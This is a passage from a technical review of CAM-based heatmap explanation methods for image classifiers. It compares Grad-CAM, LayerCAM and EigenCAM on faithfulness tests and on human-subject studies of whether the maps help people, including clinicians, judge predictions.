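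| | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: average drop (lower is better) | 13.8 | 14.3 | 67.4 |
| ResNet-50: reversed drop (higher is better) | 43.8 | 43.6 | 14.4 |
| VGG-16: average drop | 22.7 | 22.5 | 72.4 |
| VGG-16: reversed drop | 38.7 | 37.7 | 15.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0: average drop | 25.0 | 30.6 | 69.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0: reversed drop | 37.9 | 34.6 | 16.0 |
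| Swin-T: average drop | 31.9 | 32.2 | 73.2 |
| Swin-T: reversed drop | 39.1 | 39.6 | 15.3 |

Both methods did far better than random weights. Grad-CAM beat LayerCAM on ten of the twelve networks for each measure, usually by about a point or less. Its lead on ResNet-50 is a little more convincing than it looks, because broad maps tend to score better on both tests and LayerCAM's maps were broader, with an average heat of 42% compared with 38% for Grad-CAM.

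### A test outside images

Xu and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on a ResNet-34 that recognises speakers by voice. The network's input is a spectrogram, an image of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other, so the heatmap methods work as they do for photographs.

The researchers changed the deletion test to stop masking once the remaining pixels were below 20% of the maximum heat, to avoid the random phase at the end. They also divided each further loss of accuracy by the share of the input already masked, so early losses count more. Higher scores are better in this version. They dropped the insertion test because three heatmap methods had produced almost identical insertion curves in an earlier study.

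| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 15.50 | 12.58 | 10.27 | 9.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 10.14 | 9.40 | 8.90 | 10.12 |

LayerCAM scores highest in the first three stages of the network and Grad-CAM in the last, which fits what the two methods were designed for. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours shallow layers. Maps from shallow layers follow the fine lines of the voice, while the broad patches from deep layers also cover silence, and masking silence removes nothing. A map may therefore score well only because it highlights sound.

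In a second experiment, they joined half a clip of speaker A to half a clip of speaker B and generated a heatmap for each speaker. An ideal method would put all the heat for each speaker in that speaker's half.

| Share of the heat in speaker A's half | Explaining A | Explaining B |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, stage 1 | 51.7% | 46.1% |
| Grad-CAM, stage 1 | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| LayerCAM, stage 4 | 57.7% | 48.2% |
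| Grad-CAM, stage 4 | 76.3% | 19.6% |

LayerCAM at the first stage had the best masking score but hardly separated the two speakers, while Grad-CAM at the last stage separated them clearly. This comparison covers only one pair of speakers.

Two details make the masking scores harder to interpret. The masking starts at 2% of the input and the formula counts only the losses after that, so the scores leave out the effect of masking the hottest 2%. The paper's formula for LayerCAM also lacks the step that discards negative gradients, which makes it the formula for HiResCAM. If the code followed the printed formula, the results are weak evidence about LayerCAM.

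### Scrambling the network's weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that keeps the image fixed, replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, and computes the heatmap again. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot have shown what the network learned. A related test retrains the network on shuffled labels. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passed these tests. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

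Scrambling the final classifier's weights, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did in their test, cannot change EigenCAM's map. Scrambling the convolutional layers' weights changes the activations and therefore normally the map, but the new map may still resemble the old one.

A single layer of random filters shows why. Suppose each of $V$ filters has independent, normally distributed weights with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, and $m$ is the patch of the image under one cell. Each filter's response is then normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau \lVert m \rVert$, where $\lVert m \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The ReLU removes half of the energy on average, so the overall activation at that cell is roughly

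$$\lVert a \rVert \approx \tau \lVert m \rVert \sqrt{V/2}$$

Uncentred EigenCAM mostly follows this overall activation, so with pixel values between 0 and 1, its map of the scrambled layer would be close to a map of brightness. For a photograph of a white dog on a dark lawn, that map could look much like the trained network's. A fair test would need photographs in which the object isn't the brightest thing. Even then, a pass would show that EigenCAM depends on the learned features, but not that those features decided the class.

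Another test keeps the network the same and changes the class. The contrastive-learning researchers compared Grad-CAM's map for the predicted class with its map for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. With standard training, the similarity was 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on the ImageNet subset, so Grad-CAM's maps changed a great deal. EigenCAM's similarity would always be 1 because its map doesn't depend on the class.

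### A network with a known blind area

Removal tests give only indirect evidence of what a network used, but researchers can also build a network that provably cannot use part of the image. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, presented by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau at IJCAI 2025, is a short version of their study of the partly blocked VGG-16. It combines the experiment with a theorem about why Grad-CAM highlights areas that the network can't use.

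The theorem concerns a small, untrained network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer that computes the class score. The weights from the lower half of the pooled grid are zero, so that half has no influence. All the other weights are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If the feature maps have $h \times w$ cells before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it, and there are more than 20 filters, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at any cell satisfies

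$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right] \ge \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\, \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\, \lVert m \rVert$$

The right-hand side depends on the patch $m$ under the cell but not on the cell's position, again because the gradients are averaged. The same patch therefore has the same guaranteed minimum in the half that the network uses and in the half that it cannot use. This minimum is zero only for a completely black patch.

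The theorem shows that the heat in a blind cell is positive on average, not that every such network produces heat in every blind cell. The random weights are symmetric around zero, so before the final ReLU a cell's value is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem also applies only to networks before training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, so they also trained the blocked VGG-16.

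On that network, EigenCAM did worst of the eight methods tested. It scored 51.7% and 55.8% for heat in the blind area on the two sets of images, compared with about 22% for Grad-CAM and 49% for a uniform map. The next worst, Opti-CAM, scored 32.7% and 32.0%. EigenCAM's result follows from its design, because the convolutional layers respond to both animals in each image and EigenCAM cannot detect the block that comes after those layers.

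### Grad-CAM's weights as Shapley values

The blocked network shows when a map is wrong, but it doesn't give the correct value for each cell. Cai proposes the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player's share is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, taken over every possible order of joining.

In Cai's account, each position in the target layer's grid is a player, which contributes the activations of all channels at that position. The payoff is the class score or a related quantity, and the activations at an absent position are zero. A 7 by 7 grid has more than 500 trillion possible subsets of positions, so Cai approximates the payoff by a straight line around the current activations. A position then adds the same amount in whatever order the positions join, and its share is

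$$\phi_{ij} \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}$$

This is the HiResCAM map before its ReLU. Just before global average pooling, the class score is linear in the activations, so the shares are exact and Grad-CAM gives the same values. LayerCAM does not fit this account because it discards negative gradients before summing, while Cai argues that a ReLU should be applied only after the sum. EigenCAM doesn't fit either, since it never uses the payoff.

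The approximation can fail badly at earlier layers. Suppose two positions each show a wheel, and the score is 1 if the network detects at least one of them. Whichever wheel is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. But if both activations are well above the detection threshold, both gradients are zero and the heatmap highlights neither wheel.

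Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a correction based on second derivatives, but these are also zero in this example. In a network built from ReLUs and linear layers, the second derivatives of the class score are zero almost everywhere. The correction must then come from the logarithm of the probability, which Cai adds to the class score. This probably explains why the ADCC score on ResNet-50 rose only from 78.6 to 78.8. At the earlier layer of the Swin-T transformer, the score rose from 29.0 to 40.6, still below the 46.5 for random weights.

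The Shapley value also depends on how absence is defined. A grid with most of its positions set to zero may rarely occur in a trained network, so zeroing positions inside the network has the same problem as blanking pixels in the image.

### Why the rankings disagree

The three methods do not rank consistently across these tests. Grad-CAM did slightly better than EigenCAM in the deletion tests and much better in the blocked network. These results are compatible because most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, which usually dominates both the activations and the decision. In the blocked network and the photograph of the dog and the cat, the regions that strongly activate the convolutional layers differ from those that support the class, and EigenCAM fails in both cases.

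The faithfulness rankings also differ from the localisation rankings, sometimes for the same network. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* reports that, on the ImageNet part with standard training, 71% of the area highlighted by EigenCAM lay inside the object's outline, compared with 63% for Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM had a slightly better deletion score. If a network recognises a dog mainly by its head, a map that also covers the body scores higher on overlap, but deleting the body barely changes the prediction.

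The researchers consider their localisation results too noisy to support a ranking, because the pointing game score of 0.84 has a spread of 0.37. But individual hits and misses have almost exactly that spread when 84% are hits. The uncertainty of the average depends on the number of photographs and should be much smaller, so the difference between 71% and 63% may well be real.

LayerCAM often overlaps objects better than Grad-CAM does, but in Cai's tests at the last layer it was usually slightly less faithful. Cai concludes that researchers should evaluate explanation and localisation separately, and leaves out overlap scores. But each removal score is itself biased towards either broad or finely detailed maps. Even in the original Grad-CAM paper, the heatmaps agreed only weakly with the occlusion test.

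For a particular model, a targeted experiment may be more useful than any of these averages. If the heatmap for "car" highlights the road, one can realistically replace the road with grass and run the classifier again. A large fall in the "car" score would support the heatmap. It would also be direct evidence, independent of the heatmap, that the classifier wrongly relies on the road.

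## What the maps do for the people who use them

Studies with people measure four outcomes: whether people like or trust a heatmap, whether they can name the class it explains, whether they can predict or catch the model's mistakes, and whether they do their own task better, such as finding a tumour. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a radiologist can like a heatmap but read the scan no better with it. Almost all the experiments used Grad-CAM.

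### Naming the class and choosing the better network

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. The studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, which adds pixel-level detail to the heatmap, rather than the plain heatmap.

In the first study, 43 workers looked at maps made from photographs with two kinds of labelled object and said which kind each map showed. They were right for 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps and 44.44% of the maps from guided backpropagation alone. Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for every class, so its maps gave workers little help in choosing. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution, an older pixel-level method, raised the figure from 53.33% to 61.23%. Guessing would give 50%, so workers did only 11 points better than chance with the best maps. The study therefore shows that Grad-CAM adds information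 about the class, though many workers still couldn't read it.

In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, and rated which network seemed more reliable. VGG-16 was the better classifier, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 for AlexNet. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could compare only the maps. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

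The workers favoured VGG-16, the better network, with either kind of map, and somewhat more strongly with Grad-CAM. They may have recognised better evidence, or VGG-16's maps may just have looked neater. The study contained no wrong predictions, so we can't tell from it whether the workers would have noticed one.

### A gender shortcut in a classifier of doctors and nurses

Grad-CAM's best-known practical success also comes from Selvaraju and colleagues. They trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each word. The network did well on other images from the search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%.

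The network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The errors came from the training photographs, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90%. They describe the test set used after retraining as more balanced, so if the earlier accuracy was measured on a different set, part of the gain may come from the change of images.

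Nobody tried to find the fault without heatmaps, so the case doesn't show that they were necessary. Sorting the errors by gender would also have revealed it, but the researchers would first have had to think of gender, and the maps gave them a reason to. They still had to work out what the shortcut was, because a highlighted face could mean that the network relied on gender, age or a surgical mask.

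These users had built the network. They had time to look through many maps, and they could test their suspicion by changing the training data. Someone who has to accept or reject a single prediction is in a much weaker position.

### Judging whether a prediction is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, gave 320 lay users this kind of decision. Each user saw a photograph, the label that a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of these:

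- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class confidence as high as possible
- a heatmap from a salient-object detector, a separate network that marks the main object and knows nothing about the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label, called nearest neighbours

About half the users judged ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. A third of the images were correctly classified, a third were misclassified, and a third were adversarial images, which were also misclassified. The table gives the average share of correct decisions.

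| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made practically no difference to users, while nearest neighbours helped them. In one example from the study, the network labelled a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet". The heatmap highlights the bird, as it would for a correct label. The nearest neighbours show real lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so the user can see the mistake.

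On dog breeds, no explanation helped, and extremal perturbation and nearest neighbours made people significantly worse at judging the labels. The neighbours were often images of a breed that a lay person could hardly tell from the real one. Two-thirds of all the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group that judged dog breeds. The participants did not know this proportion, and users rarely face so many errors in practice.

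Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated the results for a normal mix of images without adversarial ones, where heatmaps seem more helpful. On ImageNet, accepting or rejecting labels automatically by a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. All three heatmaps, including the one from the salient-object detector, beat the automatic rule by roughly 6 to 8 points, so the benefit may come from drawing attention to the main object, which requires no information about the classifier. For dog breeds, the automatic rule was right 81.1% of the time, and only people shown nearest neighbours did better, at 82.9%.

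The Grad-CAM maps didn't help their users much, even though the maps came from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, where the method is normally accurate about what each location adds to the class score.

Localisation scores were poor predictors of which maps would help users. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between a map's IoU and users' accuracy was 0.22, so IoU accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For dog images and for extremal perturbation, the correlations between users' accuracy and all three localisation scores were between −0.12 and 0.07.

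The machine learning experts tested, like the lay users, were less accurate with Grad-CAM heatmaps than with nearest neighbours. Among 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, the five given Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time and the six given nearest neighbours 76.7%, though these groups are tiny.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) removed another source of help by hiding the class names, because people who read "lorikeet" can use what they know about lorikeets and ignore the map. It tested four explanation methods in 19 studies, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers (950 in total), using ImageNet photographs and a collection of 200 bird species.

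In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In another, they saw four possible classes, each with its own explanation, and picked the class they thought was correct and the one they thought the model had chosen. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM.

| | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Believed a prediction that was right | 72.4% | 70.8% |
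| Believed a prediction that was wrong | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class out of four, model right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Picked the correct class out of four, model wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Picked the model's choice out of four, model right | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Picked the model's choice out of four, model wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

Workers believed most predictions, right or wrong. For birds, the share they believed differed by only 5 percentage points between correct and incorrect predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

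When workers compared four maps, they did much better if the model was right. If it was wrong, they did about as well as guessing, which would give 25%. This result is partly built into the task. A faithful map shows the model's evidence, so when the prediction is wrong, the map for the model's chosen class should still look the most convincing. For birds, workers identified the model's chosen class more than half the time, but the maps didn't help them judge whether that choice was correct.

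The usual scaling, which hides how high each class score is, probably made the task harder. Showing the true class name to workers in the ImageNet study did not help. When the model was right, their success rate fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2%. The researchers suspect that the name led workers to choose the map that best covered the object.

Even so, the workers wanted explanations. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. These averages cover all four methods. The workers therefore valued explanations most where a false sense of understanding could do the most harm. After learning how they had scored, they also lowered their average rating of their own understanding from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

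### Predicting how often a classifier is right

Someone deciding whether to use a classifier needs to judge its general accuracy, not one prediction. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgement with 166 graduates in information and communication technology, about half of whom had never used such maps. Each participant worked with one of three methods: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. LIME changes parts of the image, measures how the output changes, and marks the segments that affect the output most.

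For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps. They estimated what percentage of images in that class a ResNet-50 would classify correctly and then predicted which of six other images it would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the estimate, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong answers about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
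| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |

People made significantly better estimates with Grad-CAM than with the other two methods, and gave significantly fewer wrong answers than with LIME. Their satisfaction and trust did not differ between methods, so asking them only how they liked the maps would not have shown which method to choose.

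Grad-CAM's advantage is small and may come from how the maps were displayed. Participants saw the Grad-CAM colours over a clearly visible photograph. The photograph was only faintly visible in the LIME maps and absent from the guided backpropagation maps, so those groups had to match the map with the original above it. Kares and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they presented each method in its usual way.

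The study compared the three methods with one another but not with a group that saw no maps, so it doesn't show whether any of the maps helped. There is some reason to doubt that they did. ResNet-50 classifies roughly three-quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. Unless it misclassified many more of the test images than usual, a participant who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

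The automatic measures again gave a different ranking. Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven, including deletion, but participants estimated accuracy better with Grad-CAM. One localisation score was more useful here than in the two earlier studies. Participants' estimates were better for Grad-CAM maps with more energy inside the object's box. With only 12 classes, this association could easily depend on which classes the researchers sampled.

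### Recognising a scene from the highlighted part

Another way to test a map is to hide everything except the highlighted area. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) kept only the most important 5% of each photograph visible. Participants read a word such as "lighthouse" for one second, then saw the visible part of a photograph and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. Their speed and errors measure how well people can recognize the class from that part alone.

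The visible parts came from four sources. Two were heatmap methods applied to a ResNet-152: Grad-CAM and XRAI, which divides the image into segments and scores each one using pixel gradients. The other two came from 25 people in an earlier study, who either had their eye movements recorded while they classified the photographs or drew around the area they considered most relevant.

In the first experiment, 24 people could often rule out a wrong word by colour alone, since a brown surface is unlikely to belong to an office. The second experiment, with 24 new participants, used only similar pairs: lighthouse and windmill, office and dining room, desert and wheat field. It gave these results:

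| | Grad-CAM | XRAI | Eye movements | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: errors | 15.0% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Objects: response time | 1,059 ms | 947 ms | 900 ms | 828 ms |
| Indoor scenes: errors | 6.0% | 16.2% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Indoor scenes: response time | 976 ms | 1,292 ms | 1,026 ms | 995 ms |
| Landscapes: errors | 15.0% | 19.4% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| Landscapes: response time | 1,002 ms | 1,088 ms | 1,014 ms | 947 ms |

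Grad-CAM was the worst source for objects but as good as the human sources for indoor scenes. XRAI showed the opposite pattern, and the two did not differ significantly for landscapes. The researchers looked at the images for an explanation. Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the more informative top. XRAI tended to show single areas with clear edges, such as a computer monitor, which looks like a dark square without its surroundings. In dining rooms, Grad-CAM tended to show the dishes on the table.

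In a third experiment, 32 of the participants rated how well each part showed its class, from 1 to 10. The ratings followed the same pattern, with Grad-CAM at 6.7 and XRAI at 8.6 on objects, and Grad-CAM at 7.2 and XRAI at 4.5 on indoor scenes. So people's ratings can agree with their performance, but here they knew the right answer and rated how well they could see it, which is easier than judging whether a map helps them understand a classifier.

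When the ResNet was given the same parts, the heatmap methods that worked for each scene were largely the same as for people. Results for the parts chosen by humans differed between people and the network. An area that is informative for a person is not always informative for the network, and a heatmap is supposed to show what is informative for the network.

In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) uncovered 102 photographs step by step, starting with the parts that an explanation method ranked highest, and asked people to name the object. The three methods tested, none of them a CAM method, often uncovered different regions, but people recognised the objects almost equally well with each. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence of which regions a network used.

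Changing a map can also easily make the object more recognisable without explaining more about the classifier. In *Feature CAM*, Clement, Yang and Cheng (2024) asked 25 graduate students in computing to match a map to one of a few photographs. The success rate was 48% with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and a related method, and between 76% and 96% with five versions of Feature CAM. The students' ratings also rose from about 1 to between 3.2 and 4.1 on a scale from 0 to 6. Feature CAM combines the heatmap with edges that a separate network detects in the photograph. The students could recognise the object because these edges showed its outline, but the outline contains no information about the classifier.

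### Clinicians and developers

No published study appears to compare Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and EigenCAM by what people achieve with them, and none seems to measure whether LayerCAM or EigenCAM makes inspectors or clinicians more accurate. The evidence on these two methods consists of ratings by a few specialists and reports from developers.

EigenCAM did poorly in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, where two dermatologists ranked maps from a melanoma classifier. Both put Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in the top two and Score-CAM third. One ranked EigenCAM fourth, ahead of LIME, and the other ranked it last. The first described EigenCAM's map as a rectangle over the central area, and the second objected that "it only points to the lesion". This is expected because a mole in the middle of a photograph is likely to dominate the first principal component,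 which EigenCAM uses to make its map. Such a map adds nothing for a dermatologist, who can already see the mole. But two people's preferences are weak evidence, and they don't show that anyone made better diagnoses with Grad-CAM.

The same property can be useful to developers. *Deep Learning for Pathology* checked EigenCAM maps throughout the training of a model for colorectal tissue. Early versions sometimes responded strongly to empty areas or debris, even when they classified the image correctly, so the researchers added training images with similar artefacts. EigenCAM suits this task because the researchers wanted to know what the network responded to, not why it chose a class. As with the doctors and nurses, though, nobody tested how many faults the developers would have found without the maps.

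*Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* is the closest case for LayerCAM. The researchers made maps for 3,667 X-rays at every main block of a DenseNet-121. The deepest layer highlighted a broad area over the heart. Slightly shallower layers highlighted tighter regions, often around the left ventricle, where the abnormalities are. In the shallow layers, the patterns varied widely between X-rays. A doctor shown only one of these maps would get a different impression depending on the layer, but the study didn't test how doctors would use them.

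The most favourable result for a clinical task comes from Grad-CAM. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. However, they had already seen every image once before the heatmaps were added, so practice or memory could account for some or all of the gain. A fair test would show half the images with heatmaps first, or use different images for the two rounds. It would also need a group that sees the model's prediction without a heatmap. A red spot on a nodule reveals that the model has found something, so the radiologists may have benefited from the prediction rather than the explanation.

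Surgeons were less enthusiastic in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*. Heatmaps had the lowest average score of the explanations they tried, especially for usefulness. One surgeon objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions", which is true of a map scaled by its own maximum. Others found that the maps concentrated on the most obvious structures rather than the areas between them, where a cut is most dangerous.

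### Whether broad, fine or fragmented maps are easier to read

Many papers claim that their maps are easier for people to read because they are finer, more complete or less broken up. For LayerCAM and EigenCAM, these claims are the researchers' own judgements or inferences from example images. Examples include Ornek and Ceylan's description of EigenCAM as focused and Grad-CAM as scattered, and Saeidan's preference for LayerCAM on aphids.

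Some evidence suggests that maps made of scattered pixels are less useful to people. Müller and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people classified images more accurately from connected regions than from pixelated ones. Nguyen and colleagues dropped three pixel-level methods after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. In the 2025 experiment, people also made slightly worse estimates with guided backpropagation, which mostly marks fine edges, than with Grad-CAM, although the display could explain the difference.

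It's unclear whether this applies to LayerCAM. Its patches usually cover many neighbouring pixels, so even a fragmented LayerCAM map is far more connected than a map of single pixels. The experiment with the visible 5% also leaves the question of breadth open, because it gave every method the same area.

The effect of a map's shape probably depends on the task. An inspector who counts scratches might report three when LayerCAM has split one into fragments, or miss a second defect that EigenCAM doesn't highlight. If the inspector only has to decide whether to reject the part, neither mistake matters. A broad Grad-CAM region might be enough for that decision, but it could slow down someone who has to find a hairline crack inside it. These are inferences, and an experiment with inspectors could easily contradict them.

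### Why people may trust a tidy map too much

People usually check whether the hot area of a heatmap is where the evidence should be. This check can expose a fault, as it did with the classifier for doctors and nurses. It is much less useful for confirming that a prediction is right. Heat on the road under a car is a reason for suspicion, but heat on a mole fits both a correct and an incorrect diagnosis of melanoma, because the evidence would be on the mole either way.

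Suppose a classifier identifies 80 of 100 birds correctly, and people accept its predictions at the same rates as the workers in *HIVE*. They would accept 58 of the 80 correct predictions and 13 of the 20 wrong ones, so 81% of the 71 predictions they accept would be right. If they accepted every prediction, 80% would be right, and they would not reject 22 correct ones. The heatmap may make people feel they have checked a prediction while barely helping them tell whether it is right.

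Selvaraju and colleagues saw the persuasive effect as an advantage. They examined photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified and found that the maps made the mistakes "seem justifiable". A developer who knows the right answer may learn from the map that the photograph was ambiguous, but someone who doesn't know it sees the same justification with no indication that it supports a mistake.

Evaluations by experts can add to the problem. In *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment*, two radiologists, one of them a co-author, judged 100 Grad-CAM maps. The highlighted regions agreed closely with the radiologists' assessment, with a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that radiologists found the maps plausible, but not that the model used those regions or that a doctor could use the maps to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *XRelevanceCAM*, which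 introduces a method for images taken during surgery, says that surgeons place more trust in explanations closer to clinical knowledge. That may well be true, but a method that always highlighted what surgeons expect would then earn the most trust without explaining how the model reached its answer.

A heatmap can look tidy because of steps that have little to do with the classifier's evidence, such as interpolation and averaging the gradients. When crowd workers compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, they more often called Grad-CAM's region smoother, although its map was less accurate.

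EigenCAM probably carries the greatest risk of this kind, because its map often covers the object people expect to see highlighted, however the final classifier uses that object. *Deep Learning for Pathology* also reports using EigenCAM to validate predictions. An IoU above 0.7 between the map and the annotated tissue counted as support for the prediction, and an IoU below 0.5 triggered a manual review. The paper reports that 92.3% of the correctly classified cases passed the higher threshold, but a user can learn little from this unless far fewer of the wrong predictions passed it. If the tissue dominates the activations whether the prediction is right or wrong, the check will approve mistakes too.

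LayerCAM can mislead in a different way, by producing a convincing map for a class to which the network assigns a very low probability, as with the orchid. Its finer outlines may also make the explanation look more precise than it is. No study has tested whether people trust maps more when the outlines are finer.

Showing the class score beside the map would help with the surgeon's objection, as would scaling the maps for competing classes by one shared maximum. For vertebral fractures, *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* also proposes showing one map for "fracture" and one for "no fracture", so that clinicians have to consider the evidence for both. EigenCAM can't be used this way because its two maps would be identical. The proposed method also selects the most persuasive map for each side, which could bring back the original problem, since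 the most persuasive map need not be the most faithful.
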